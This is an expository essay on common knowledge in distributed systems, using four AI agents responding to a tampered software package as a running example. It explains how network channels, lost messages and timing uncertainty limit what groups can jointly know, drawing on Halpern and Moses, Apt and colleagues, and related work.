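# Common knowledge among AI agents and the communication channels it requires

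## What common knowledge is and when a group of AI agents needs it

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis coined the term in 1969, in a book on social conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Friedell had already treated the idea mathematically in 1967, and the economist Robert Aumann did so again in 1976. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s because machines on a network can act only on the information that has reached them, and some joint actions go wrong unless each machine can rely on the others to do their part. The central work is Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), and most of what follows is based on it.

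Groups of AI agents are networks of this kind. An agent here is a program, usually one running a language model, that receives messages, keeps some record of them and acts. Suppose four such agents, A, B, C and D, maintain one software service, and A finds that someone has tampered with a package that all four use. This fact is p, and an alert is any message that states p. The agents' safe options depend on who knows p and, for some responses, on what each agent knows about the others' knowledge.

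### What it means for an agent to know p

Halpern and Moses define "know" in terms of an agent's record and the situations the system could be in, given its programs and channels, without reference to minds. Agent i cannot tell the actual situation from any other possible situation in which its record would be the same. Agent i knows p, written K_i p, if p is true in the actual situation and in all those i cannot tell from it. B, with no alert on record, does not know p, because its record would be the same if the package were sound.

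Knowledge in this sense is never wrong, since the actual situation is always one of those on the list. It also depends on what could have happened, not only on what did. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes a message that leaves at time 1 and arrives at time 2. If every message takes exactly one step to arrive, the sender knows at time 2 that this one has arrived. If messages can go missing, the sender does not know this, even though the same events took place.

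Under this definition, an agent knows whatever follows from its record, whether or not it draws the conclusion. Moses even applies the word "know" to the switch of a bedside lamp. A language model can therefore count as knowing about an alert in its context even if it fails to act on it. Impossibility results still hold for such a model, because an action that is impossible for a perfect reasoner is also impossible for a worse one. Positive results need more care, since they may rely on conclusions the model fails to draw. Memory needs care too, because an agent that discards old messages can lose knowledge it once had.

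### From one agent's knowledge to the group's

The weakest state of group knowledge is distributed knowledge, where someone who had all the members' records would know p. Suppose A had only the checksum (a short fingerprint) of the installed package, and B had only the checksum that the publisher lists. Neither would know p, but someone with both checksums would. The main example starts one level up, where one member, A, knows p.

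Mutual knowledge, written E p, means that all four know p. It implies nothing about what they know of each other. Suppose A sends B, C and D a private alert each, and all three arrive. E p now holds, but B has no evidence that A wrote to C. "B knows that C knows p", or K_B K_C p, is a piece of nested knowledge. If everyone knows that everyone knows p, written E^2 p, then sixteen such statements are true, one for each ordered choice of two agents with repeats allowed. E^k p takes 4^k of them. Common knowledge, C p, is E^k p for every k. (The C stands for "common" and has nothing to do with agent C.)

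These levels can be equivalent. Halpern and Moses point out that if all the agents' knowledge rests on the contents of a single shared memory, whatever they know between them is already common knowledge. A log would be such a memory if it were part of all four agents' records at every moment, but not if each agent only consulted it from time to time. When the agents keep separate records and communicate by messages, each level is strictly stronger than the one below.

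The endless list E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on is one of three equivalent definitions of common knowledge. Taken literally it looks like an impossible amount of thinking. The fixed-point definition removes that worry:

C p = E(p and C p)

When a group has common knowledge of p, everyone knows p and everyone knows that the group is in this state. A public announcement can put a group into this state without anyone having to work through each level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" separately. If E means "everyone knows", common knowledge of p, written C p, is a solution of the equation X = E(p and X). The equation has other solutions. A contradiction satisfies it, since both sides are then false everywhere, and so does common knowledge of "p and q" for any further fact q. C p is the greatest solution, meaning the least demanding one, which all the others imply.

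The remaining definition is the most useful for finding out whether common knowledge holds. It represents each possible situation as a dot and joins two dots with a line labelled B if agent B cannot tell them apart, with similar lines for the other agents. E p holds at a dot if p is true at every dot within one line of it, and E^k p holds if p is true at every dot within k lines. C p holds if p is true at every dot that can be reached by a chain of lines of any length and any mix of members' labels, so one chain to a dot where p is false is enough to show that p is not common knowledge.

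After A's three private alerts, such a chain has two links. B cannot tell the actual situation from one in which A wrote to B alone. In that second situation, C has heard nothing, so C cannot tell it from one in which the package is sound. E^2 p therefore fails, and so does common knowledge of p (C p), even though all four agents know p.

### Why announce what everyone knows?

The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration that the levels above E p can change what people do. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time. They all answer no to the first k−1 questions, and every muddy child answers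 yes to question k.

If only one child is muddy, she sees only clean foreheads and answers yes to the first question. If two are muddy, Alice and Bob, each sees the other's mud and answers no at first. Alice learns from Bob's "no" that she is muddy too, because he would have answered yes if her forehead were clean. She therefore answers yes to the second question, and Bob does too, by the same reasoning. Each additional muddy child adds another round.

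When k is two or more, the father announces something every child can already see. Yet if he skips the announcement and only asks his question, the children answer no forever. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, Alice knows before he speaks that someone is muddy, but she doesn't know that Bob knows, because her own forehead might be clean and Bob would then see no mud. In general, the children start with E^(k−1) of "at least one of us is muddy", and they need E^k. The announcement gives them common knowledge, which is more than enough. This works only because it was already common knowledge that they all hear and believe their father.

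Halpern and Moses note that the father's statement would not have helped at all if he had made it to each child privately. A's private alerts have the same shortcoming. Even if all four agents had found the tampering independently, they would still learn something from an alert made in front of the whole group.

### Three responses and the knowledge they need

Moses offers a rule for sorting responses, which he calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. If an agent may take an action only when some condition holds, it must *know* that the condition holds before it acts. To see why, suppose the agent acts without knowing. Then the condition fails in some situation that the agent cannot tell from the actual one. The agent's record is the same in both situations, so it would act in that one too and break the rule. One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with credit.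 If the machine is cut off from the bank, it cannot check a customer's credit, so it has to turn away even a customer with plenty of money.

The proof assumes that the agent's record determines whether it acts. It still applies to a language model that samples its words at random if the record includes the random draws, which is how Halpern and Moses handle randomized programs.

*Each agent stops installing the package.* Suppose a needless stop would delay other fixes, so an agent may stop only if p is true. Each agent then has to know p but doesn't need to know anything about the others, so one alert to each is enough. If the team would rather stop on suspicion alone, its agents don't need to know p.

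*C rolls back, but only after B has stopped.* C can restore the last clean version, but if B is still installing, B's next run will reinstall the tampered package. So C must know that B has stopped. B stops only when it knows p, so C must also know that B knows p. B can give C this knowledge by sending a message that it has stopped. If D may restart the service only after the rollback, D must know that C knows that B knows p. Moses proves that this pattern holds for a sequence of any length, provided that each agent remembers having acted and that the starting fact, once true, stays true. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2012) gives a commercial example in which Charlie deposits money, a partner then signs a contract, and a supplier delivers only after the signature. The supplier must know that the partner knows of the deposit.

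*All four agents switch credentials at the same instant.* The tampered package may have leaked the keys the agents use to reach the service. Suppose the service works only while all four use matching keys. This response then needs common knowledge, because the agents must switch together or not at all.

### The coordinated attack and Proposition 4

An old story about two generals, which Jim Gray introduced to computer science in 1978, illustrates the reason. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, North and South, have no plan in advance and can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or be captured.

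Suppose one general, North, sends another, South, a message to attack at dawn. The message arrives, but North doesn't know that and won't attack without knowing it, so South sends an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but South doesn't know it did, and knows that North won't attack without it. If North confirms receipt, North can't be sure that the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds one level of nested knowledge but leaves the latest sender unsure. Because any message may be lost, the generals can never safely attack.

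They lack common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove in their Proposition 4 that, under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The proof carries over to the four agents if we assume that each agent's record determines whether it switches and that the protocol is correct. Correct here means that, in every possible situation, an agent switches only if the other three switch at the same instant. Let s be the fact "all four are switching now".

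1. Take any situation in which s is true, and any agent, say B. In every situation that B cannot tell from it, B's record is the same, so B switches there too.
2. Since the protocol is correct, A, C and D switch wherever B does. So s is true in every situation that B cannot tell from the one we started with. By definition, B knows s.
3. The same holds for A, C and D. Wherever s is true, E s is true.
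4. Now follow any chain of the members' uncertainties from a situation in which s is true. After one link s is still true, by step 3. The same reasoning then covers the next link, and every link after it. No chain reaches a situation in which s is false, so s is common knowledge.

The agents therefore have common knowledge of the switch. If they may switch only when p is true, they also have common knowledge of the tampering, because p is then true wherever s is, and no chain reaches a situation in which p is false either. Moses proves the general version, for any precondition of any simultaneous action. He applies it to the "firing squad" problem, in which all agents must act at the same instant after any one of them has received a go signal. The earliest they can act is when the signal's arrival becomes common knowledge.

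No finite level of knowledge can replace C p here. If enough messengers get through, the generals can reach E^k of many facts for any finite k, but they still cannot attack. The muddy children, by contrast, need only E^k.

Common knowledge also has to arise for everyone at once. No member can know that p is common knowledge while another does not, so all four records must change at the same instant. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) treats this as a fault in the definition and replaces the shared instant with an event for each agent. When A sends the alert, it knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew p when sending it, and so on. The two definitions agree wherever knowledge does not change over time, and the new one may well be closer to what people ordinarily mean. But agents that must switch at the same instant need the older, stricter kind, and "common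 knowledge" without qualification refers to that kind.

### Most safety responses need less

Few safety responses resemble the credential switch. An agent that refuses a request, isolates its own machine or reports to a human operator acts on its own knowledge. Clean-up in a fixed order requires nested knowledge, but only in one direction, since B can stop without knowing anything about C.

Even switching to new credentials requires common knowledge only if the service tolerates no mismatch. If it accepts both old and new keys for ten minutes, the agents need only switch within ten minutes of one another. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar case in which messengers between two generals always arrive within a fixed time, so one general sends the order and attacks immediately, and the other attacks on receiving it. If one agent could replace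 all four keys in a single operation, its own knowledge would be enough. If the team can accept a small risk that one agent switches alone, each agent can act on a high probability that the others will switch too.

So how much knowledge a response needs depends on how closely the agents must coordinate their actions, not on how serious p is. The designers of the service often chose that degree of coordination and could change it.

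### Who shares a channel with whom

Which of these states the agents can reach depends on their channels. Apt, Witzel and Zvesper (2009), in *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures*, describe channels with a hypergraph: the set of agents, together with the groups that share a channel. Each such group is a hyperedge. An agent can send a message to any hyperedge it belongs to, and in their model all members receive it at the same moment and every message is true. A pair is the smallest useful hyperedge, and it carries point-to-point messages. Four agents can have, among others, these communication hypergraphs:

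- **A line.** The hyperedges are the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D. An alert from A reaches D only if B and C both pass it on.
- **A star.** The pairs are A–B, A–C and A–D. A can write to each of the others, and they can reach one another only through A.
- **All pairs.** There are six hyperedges, one for every two agents. Anyone can write to anyone, but no message ever goes to three agents at once.
- **One channel for all.** The only hyperedge is the whole group, and every message goes to all four.

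Knowing the layout can help an agent infer what others know. Suppose A's alert travels down the line and D hears it from C. If D knows the layout, D knows that B knows p, because C could have heard it only from B. If D does not know the layout, D can conclude nothing about B, because A might have written to C directly. If all pairs are connected, A can write to C directly, so the extra links leave D knowing less about B unless C's message names its source.

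On the line, B passes the alert to C but cannot tell whether C passed it on. D knows that B knows p, but B does not know that D knows p. If B stops installing the moment it learns p, D knows enough to roll back after B has stopped, but B and D do not know enough to switch credentials together.

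## Which agents must share a channel when messages are instant and truthful

If every message on the line goes to a pair, no number of messages will let B and D switch credentials together. Apt and colleagues prove this within a simple model of communication. Under its rules, a group gains common knowledge of a fact like p only from a message that reaches the whole group at once. The exact rules matter because real systems may break some of them.

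### The model

Each agent starts with private facts, and at first only that agent knows whether they are true. In the running example, the tampering p is A's private fact. As before, messages carry true facts and arrive instantly. Recipients also see who sent each message and on which channel.

A state consists of the true facts and the messages sent so far. Each agent's record contains only the agent's own facts and the messages on its own channels. States do not include the times of messages, and agents have no clock. No agent is ever obliged to send a message, so A may discover the tampering and tell no one.

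Apt and colleagues study two versions of this model. In "telling", agents may send only their own facts. In "forwarding", they may also send facts they have learned from others, so a forwarded fact must have reached its sender through a chain of messages that started with the fact's owner. On the line, A's alert cannot get past B with telling alone, because p isn't B's fact, so A can be sure that C has not heard about the tampering. With forwarding, A loses that certainty as soon as it has told B, since B may have told C.

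With telling alone, if B knows that C knows p, then p is already common knowledge between them. A must have sent p to a channel that includes both B and C, because B has no other way to find out what A told C, and that message makes p common knowledge between them. This no longer follows with forwarding. On the line, D knew that B knew p, but B did not know that D knew p. AI agents can usually repeat what they have received, so forwarding is the more realistic version, and the rest of this section assumes it.

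### A message to the whole group

The main result, Corollary 4.4 in the paper by Apt and colleagues, is that a group of two or more agents has common knowledge of a basic fact if and only if someone has sent that fact to a channel that includes the whole group. A basic fact is one that belongs to some agent, like p, as opposed to a statement about who knows what. The channel may have other members, and the sender need not own the fact.

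If A sends p to a channel for all four agents, p becomes common knowledge. The message is in everyone's record, so it is also in every state that B cannot tell from the actual one. In those states it is in C's record, so it is in every state that C cannot tell from them, and so on along any chain. Since all messages are true, p is true in every state that a chain reaches.

To show that nothing less is enough, Apt and colleagues remove messages step by step, in such a way that some member of the group never notices. Here is how it goes on the line, after A has told B, B has told C and C has told D:

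1. Remove C's message to D. A is not on that channel, so A cannot tell the new state from the old one.
2. Remove B's message to C. A is not on that channel either.
3. Remove A's message to B. D does not notice, because D's record has been empty since step 1.
4. No messages remain. Now make p false. A would notice, but D would not.

These steps form a chain of the members' uncertainties that ends in a state where p is false, so p is not common knowledge among the four.

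The same procedure works for any group, as long as no message carrying p went to all of its members. It removes the latest such message first, because no other message depends on it. That message's channel leaves out at least one member, who cannot detect the removal. Once all the messages carrying p are gone, at least one member other than the owner of p cannot tell whether p is true. Extra confirmations between pairs only make the chain longer. If even one message carrying p went to the whole group, every member would notice its removal, and the procedure could not continue.

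Apt and colleagues extend the "only if" half to any statement built from basic facts with "and", "or", "knows" and "has common knowledge", but without "not". For a group to have common knowledge of such a statement, someone must have sent the whole group at least one of the facts in it. So A and B can't have common knowledge that D knows p unless they received p together on some channel.

Suppose A and D each run their own check, and "A's check failed" and "D's check failed" are separate facts. In this model, the group has common knowledge that at least one check failed only if it has common knowledge that A's failed or common knowledge that D's failed. In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, the father gives the children common knowledge that someone is muddy without giving them common knowledge of who. He can do this because his message is an "or" statement, whereas agents in the model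 can send only basic facts.

### Five networks for four agents

Suppose every agent that hears the alert forwards it on all its channels. All four agents then know p on each of the five networks below. The agents form eleven subgroups of two or more members (six pairs, four triples and the full group). The networks differ in how many of these subgroups have common knowledge of p.

| Channels | Largest groups with common knowledge of p | Subgroups with it, out of 11 |
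|---|---|---|
| Line: A–B, B–C, C–D | The three linked pairs | 3 |
| Star: A–B, A–C, A–D | The three linked pairs | 3 |
| All six pairs | Every pair | 6 |
| Two triples: A–B–C and B–C–D | Both triples | 7 |
| One channel for all | All four agents | 11 |

On the star, A has common knowledge of p with each of the other agents separately. But not everyone knows that everyone knows p, so E^2 p fails, as it did after A's three private alerts.

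Connecting every pair of agents achieves E^2 p but not E^3 p. B and C have exchanged the alert, so each knows that the other knows p, and the same is true of every other pair. But E^3 p requires, among other things, that B knows that C knows that D knows p, and B has not seen what C and D sent each other. As far as B can tell, C may have heard only from B, in which case C would not know whether D had heard.

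The two overlapping triples give common knowledge to more subgroups than all six pairs do, with only two channels. A sends the alert to A–B–C, and B or C forwards it to B–C–D. Although the triples share two members, the four subgroups that contain both A and D, including the full group, still lack common knowledge. D knows that A knows p, because p is A's own fact, but A does not know that the alert has reached D.

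The agents that must act together are therefore the ones that need to share a channel. If only B, C and D hold keys that have to match, the second triple is enough for p to be common knowledge among them, and A needn't be on it. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) found a similar pattern among people who each want to take part in something only if enough others do. The smallest networks that let them coordinate sort them into stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. The network does two things for them: people in a later stage learn about those who come before them, and people in the same stage gain common knowledge among themselves. In the tampering example, a rollback that has to wait until B has stopped needs information about an earlier stage, and a simultaneous credential switch needs common knowledge within a stage.

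Research on gossip protocols, in which agents exchange all their secrets in two-person telephone calls, partly answers whether pairs could do better if agents could send more than basic facts. According to *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips* (2017), two agents who have just spoken have common knowledge that both know the secrets they exchanged. The whole group can reach any finite level of shared knowledge, where level 1 means that everyone knows every secret and level 2 means that everyone knows that everyone does. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (2019) describes a centrally planned schedule that takes n agents to level k in (k+1)(n−2) calls. Four agents need four calls for level 1, six for level 2 and eight for level 3. Because each level takes two more calls and common knowledge includes every level, this schedule never reaches common knowledge in a finite number of calls.

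### Forwarded emails and hidden copies

Unlike messages in the basic model, emails can contain a forwarded message and have hidden recipients (BCC). In *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges*, Sietsma and Apt (2011) prove that forwarding an email to more and more people can never make it common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a message only if its members share an email that contains it. For groups of three or more, this must be a single email on which every member openly appears as sender or recipient.

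Their example has four people and four emails:

- Clare writes to Alma and Daniel.
- Alma forwards this to Bob.
- Bob forwards Alma's email to Clare and Daniel, with a hidden copy to Alma.
- Alma forwards Bob's email to Clare and Daniel, with a hidden copy to Bob.

All four have now seen Clare's message, most of them several times. It still isn't common knowledge among them, because no email openly lists all four. The last two emails reached everyone, but each had one secret recipient. If Alma had listed Bob openly in the last email, the message would have become common knowledge.

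Forwarding a message produces nested common knowledge. When Alma forwards Clare's message to Bob, Alma and Bob gain common knowledge that Clare, Alma and Daniel have common knowledge of it. Clare and Daniel don't learn that Alma told Bob.

Hidden copies also make it very hard to know exactly who received an email, because ordinary recipients can never rule out that the sender secretly copied someone else. Sietsma and Apt show that a group of three or more gains common knowledge of the full recipient list only if the email went to every agent in the system and emails that the group shares later reveal each hidden recipient. That result assumes the emails contain only uninterpreted notes. If emails could contain statements about other emails, the sender could tell the group who the hidden recipients were.

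### What agents gain by knowing the network

Example 4.10 in the paper by Apt and colleagues is the earlier case of the line, where D needs to know the layout to work out that B knows p. They prove that knowing the layout makes no difference to statements that contain neither "not" nor nested knowledge. For example, whether D knows p, or whether a group has common knowledge of p, depends only on what the agents have sent. An agent that doesn't know the layout has to allow for every possible channel, which is equivalent to common knowledge that every subgroup has a channel.

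An agent can know the full layout and still not know which other agents know p. Suppose A has links to B and C, B and C each have a link to D, and F has a link only to D. If F hears the alert from D, F knows that it came through B or C and that at least one of them therefore knows p, but not which one.

Agents who know the network can also learn from silence. In Example 3.1, nobody has sent anything, and it is common knowledge that the whole group shares a single channel. For our four agents, it is then common knowledge that B does not know p, because C and D would have seen any message in which A told B. The theorem about group-wide messages does not rule this out, because the statement "B does not know p" contains a "not".

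This kind of common knowledge fails if C thinks that A and B might also have a private channel, because C can then no longer be sure that B hasn't heard, even if A and B have never used that channel. The silence also shows only that B is uninformed, not that the package is sound, since A may have found the tampering and kept quiet.

### Laws that hold for every protocol on a network

So far the agents could send only basic facts, and they were free to stay silent. Other researchers ask what must be true on a given network whatever protocol the agents follow. In *Knowledge in Communication Networks*, Naumov and Tao (2016) answer this for the knowledge of outside observers who each read one channel between two agents. K_e φ means that someone who reads only channel e knows φ. The protocol gives each agent a rule about the contents of its own channels, for example that B must copy everything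 from A–B to B–C.

A channel g is a gateway between two sets of channels if every path from one set to the other uses g. On the line, B–C is a gateway between A–B and C–D. The Gateway axiom is

K_e(φ → ψ) → (φ → K_g ψ)

where channel e and statement φ belong to one side of the gateway g, and ψ belongs to the other side. If φ is trivially true, the axiom reduces to K_e ψ → K_g ψ: whatever a reader of e knows about the far side, a reader of g knows too. A monitor on B–C therefore misses nothing about C–D that a monitor on A–B could have worked out.

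The proof splices two possible histories together. Suppose that K_e(φ → ψ) and φ are true in the actual history, and take any other history with the same content on g. Joining the near side of the actual history to the far side of the other one gives a possible history, because each agent's rule concerns only its own channels and the two halves agree on g. In the spliced history, the reader of e sees exactly what it sees in the actual history, so φ → ψ is true there. φ is also true there, because the near side hasn't changed. Hence ψ is true in the spliced history, and since ψ concerns only the far side, it is true in the other history too. So ψ is true in every history that the reader of g can't rule out from the content of g.

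For example, on the line, suppose a reader of A–B knows that a reader of B–C or a reader of C–D knows some fact. Then the reader of B–C must know the fact. If it did not, the axiom would imply that it knows that the reader of C–D knows the fact. But knowledge is always true, so the reader of B–C would also know the fact, which is a contradiction.

The law can fail when there is more than one route between agents. Suppose two channels connect B and C. B encrypts A's message with a random key, sends the key on one channel and the encrypted text on the other, and C decrypts the message and passes it to D. Someone who reads A–B knows what is on C–D, but someone who reads only one of the two B–C channels learns nothing about it, so neither of those channels is a gateway.

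Naumov and Tao also prove that the Gateway axiom, with the standard axioms for knowledge, yields every law of this kind that holds for all protocols on a given network. Designers can use this result to test a list of requirements about who may know what on a fixed network. Either the requirements lead to a contradiction in the logic, or the proof shows how to construct a protocol that meets them.

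*The Ryōan-ji axiom for common knowledge on hypergraphs* (Kane and Naumov, 2014) provides the counterpart for common knowledge, in networks whose channels can have more than two members. The axiom and two others form a sound and complete logic, meaning that it proves exactly those principles about common knowledge that hold for every protocol with the given channels. Corollary 4.4 is narrower but easier to apply, because it identifies the groups that have common knowledge after a particular exchange of messages.

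### How much depends on the assumptions

If messages can contain more than basic facts, such as "C knows p" or "I have not heard from D", agents on pairwise channels can reach higher finite levels of knowledge, but not common knowledge. The removal procedure still works if no message goes to the whole group, because it always starts with the latest message, and no earlier message can depend on that one.

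The procedure depends on the agents' freedom to stay silent. Suppose A's software always sends the alert to B, C and D in a single step as soon as A finds tampering, and all four know this. When B receives its copy, it no longer has to consider that A might have written to B alone. It can infer that C and D have just received theirs, that both can infer the same about the others, and so on. The alert becomes common knowledge even though the network is a star, where each channel connects only two agents.

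*Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar model of protest on a Facebook-like site. Each person will join a protest only if enough others do, and the required number is their threshold. Friends always post their thresholds on each other's walls, and a wall is visible to its owner and the owner's friends. Suppose four people form a square, each friends with two of the others. They have common knowledge of the thresholds, although Corollary 4.4 would rule this out because no wall is visible to all four. Each person can see three walls, which is enough to work out all four friendships, and because friends always post, each also knows what is on the fourth wall.

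This fails with five people in a ring. Everyone can see all five thresholds, and if each threshold is four, they would all gain by protesting together. But nobody can see whether the two people opposite them are friends, so nobody knows whether the others know enough to take part, and they all stay at home. If the network were common knowledge, as it is in Chwe's model, everyone would join. Korkmaz and colleagues prove that, when people know only their local part of the network, a group has common knowledge of its thresholds exactly when it can be split into two sides with everyone on one side friends with everyone on the other. The square can be split this way, with opposite corners on the same side, but the ring of five can't.

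Agents can also agree on what a missing reply means. *Everyone knows that everyone knows* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and Ramezanian, 2020) describes gossip protocols in which agents stop making and answering calls once they know that everyone knows all the secrets. This rule is common knowledge, so a caller can learn from an unanswered call.

These exceptions all require certainty about what other agents do. A program that copies every alert to three recipients may justify that certainty. Instructing a language model to do the same justifies it less, because the recipients must then allow for the possibility that the model did not comply. It is safer to rely on Corollary 4.4 for agents that may or may not pass on an alert.

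Agents without a shared channel can also gain common knowledge through point-to-point messages if they have a shared clock and know how long delivery can take. Ben-Zvi and Moses show in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication* that agents who communicate synchronously and always pass on everything they know can go through only a limited number of levels of mutual knowledge before they have common knowledge.

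If messages may be false, an alert no longer guarantees that p is true, so the agents can have at most common belief in p. Apt and colleagues leave that case open.

A group channel is more powerful than a set of private ones because its messages arrive instantly. Gonczarowski and Moses stress that common knowledge needs a single shared moment to arise, and instant delivery provides it. Apt and colleagues note that if agents have no guarantee about delivery times and cannot reason about time, a group message has the same effect on knowledge as a separate message to each member. In that case, the single channel for all four agents gives them no more knowledge than A's three private alerts.

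## Why late or lost messages prevent common knowledge

In the model of Apt and colleagues, a message to the whole group creates common knowledge because it reaches everyone at the same moment. On real networks, messages can go missing, take any length of time, or arrive at slightly unpredictable moments. Halpern and Moses prove that messages cannot create common knowledge in any of these three cases. Their results hold however the channels are arranged, though a shared clock offers a way around the third.

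### Every member's record changes at once

All three results rest on a simple observation, Lemma 2 in Halpern and Moses's paper. For any group and any fact p, these statements are equivalent:

- p is common knowledge in the group.
- Every member knows that p is true and that p is common knowledge.
- At least one member knows that p is true and that p is common knowledge.

The first statement implies the second by the fixed-point definition, and the second implies the third. The third implies the first because whatever an agent knows is true.

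Suppose p is not common knowledge at noon but is common knowledge one second later. If B's record had stayed the same during that second, B would have known at noon everything it knows one second later, including that p is common knowledge. So p would already have been common knowledge at noon, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to A, C and D, so all four records must change within that second. The argument also works for a millisecond.

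The lemma also implies that if even one member of the group has the same record in two situations, p is common knowledge in both or in neither.

### Messages that may never arrive

Theorem 5 covers systems in which communication is not guaranteed. Halpern and Moses take this to mean that it is possible at any moment that no further message will ever arrive, and that an agent that has received nothing for a while must consider it possible that no other agent has received anything in that time either.

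By Theorem 5, the facts that are common knowledge at any given time are exactly those that would be common knowledge if the agents had started in the same states and had the same clock readings, but no message had arrived. Messages therefore make no difference to what is common knowledge, even if every one of them happens to arrive.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages received. Suppose A sends B the alert, B acknowledges it, A confirms the acknowledgement, and all three messages arrive.

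1. A's confirmation arrived last, and A has had no reply to it. A's record would be the same if the confirmation had gone missing. By the rule above, p is common knowledge now only if it would also be common knowledge in that case.
2. In that case, the last message to arrive was B's acknowledgement. B has received nothing since the alert, so B's record would be the same if the acknowledgement had gone missing too. (A would then have had nothing to confirm, but B would not notice the difference.)
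3. Now only the alert has arrived. A has received nothing, so A's record would be the same if the alert had also gone missing.
4. No message has arrived. B does not know p, so p is not common knowledge. By steps 1 to 3, it is not common knowledge in the actual situation either.

Adding a hundred acknowledgements wouldn't help, because the same proof would still apply with a hundred more steps. Sending the alert on a group channel doesn't help either if each member's copy can be lost separately, because the sender learns that a copy is missing only if another message reports it.

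Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, concludes that the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge in such a system. He also explains that the coordinated attack problem does not include a probability that the messenger gets through because real messages often go missing due to congestion, and the probability of congestion is extremely hard to estimate.

Late or lost messages can prevent common knowledge even when it requires only finitely many levels of "everyone knows". Fagin and colleagues point out that if each agent has only finitely many possible records, common knowledge of p is equivalent to E^k p for some large enough k. The impossibility results still apply to such a system, so the agents cannot attain E^k p for that k.

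### Messages that arrive, but with no time limit

Software often resends a message until the recipient acknowledges it. If one copy eventually gets through, the message is delayed rather than lost. Theorem 7 shows that the conclusion of Theorem 5 still holds when every message arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes. The same proof works because, at any given moment, a message still on its way leaves the same records as a lost one.

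Guaranteed delivery does help with less demanding tasks, such as ensuring that if one general attacks, the other eventually attacks too. The generals can ensure this if every message eventually arrives, but not if messages may be lost.

### One second of doubt

Even when message delivery has a time limit, waiting until the limit has passed can fail to produce common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show why with an example of two processors, R2 and D2. It is common knowledge between them that every message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after a fixed delay, here one second. At 12:00:00, R2 sends D2 a message that does not mention the time.

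R2 cannot be sure that D2 has the message until 12:00:01. D2 knows that R2 has to wait one second after sending, but does not know when R2 sent the message. The message may have arrived immediately, so D2 has to wait a full second after receiving it to know that R2 knows D2 has it. R2 can work this out, but because the message may have arrived as late as 12:00:01, R2 has to wait until 12:00:02 to be sure that D2's second is over.

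| Time | What R2 knows from this time on |
|---|---|
| 12:00:01 | D2 knows that R2 sent the message |
| 12:00:02 | D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows this |
| 12:00:03 | D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows this |

Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes one more second. After an hour they have 3,600 levels, but they never reach common knowledge.

A chain of uncertainties shows the same thing. Suppose the message arrived immediately. R2 cannot rule out that it arrived at 12:00:01. If it had, D2 could not rule out that R2 had sent it only at 12:00:01. If R2 had sent it then, R2 could not rule out that it arrived at 12:00:02, and so on. However long they wait, the chain eventually reaches a situation in which R2 has not yet sent the message.

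Waiting therefore doesn't help two agents switch credentials at the same instant. If R2 switches ten seconds after sending the message and D2 switches ten seconds after receiving it, they may still switch one second apart.

The obstacle to common knowledge is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. Fagin and colleagues note that the difficulty remains even if the uncertainty is a single nanosecond, so a faster network does not remove it. A slower network would remove it if the delay were perfectly regular. For example, if every message took exactly one second, the sending of a message at 12:00:00 would be common knowledge at 12:00:01.

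Replies do not remove the uncertainty either. Gonczarowski and Moses consider two agents with unsynchronised clocks who send each other messages at every step. Each direction has its own fixed delay of at least one time unit. The agents can measure how long a round trip takes, but if it takes three units, they cannot tell whether the outward message took one unit and the reply two, or the reverse. As long as this doubt remains, no new fact becomes common knowledge between them, even if they had common knowledge of the round-trip time from the start.

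### Slight uncertainty on every network

Theorem 8 generalises the example to any system with what Halpern and Moses call temporal imprecision, meaning that the agents can never align their notions of time perfectly and one may always be slightly behind the others. They show that a system has this property if there is some uncertainty, however small, about when each agent starts up and how long each message takes. They consider this true of essentially all practical systems.

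The proof shifts one agent in time. Suppose B could have started one millisecond later, with its clock one millisecond behind. Suppose also that every message to B could have taken one millisecond longer, and every message from B one millisecond less. B would then have gone through the same sequence of records, one millisecond late. Its messages would still have reached the other agents at the same times, so their records would not have changed.

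This gives a chain with two links. The first is that A cannot tell the actual situation from the shifted one. The second is that B has the same record in the shifted situation as it actually had a millisecond ago, so B cannot tell those two situations apart. Together the links lead back one millisecond, and repeating them leads back to the moment the system started. By the rule from Lemma 2, p is common knowledge now if and only if it was common knowledge at the start, so the group can neither gain nor lose common knowledge.

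If all agents read the same clock, B cannot be a millisecond behind without noticing, so the shift is impossible and Theorem 8 does not apply. Theorems 5 and 7 still apply, so a shared clock helps create common knowledge by message only if the agents can also rely on messages to arrive in time.

### Why "broadcast" is not enough

In *How Processes Learn* (1985), Chandy and Misra show which messages nested knowledge requires when agents have no clocks or time limits to reason from. If B does not know p at first, and D later knows that C knows that B knows p, then a chain of messages must have run in the meantime from B to C and from C to D, possibly through other agents. The earlier rollback sequence, in which B reports to C and C reports to D, needs this kind of chain.

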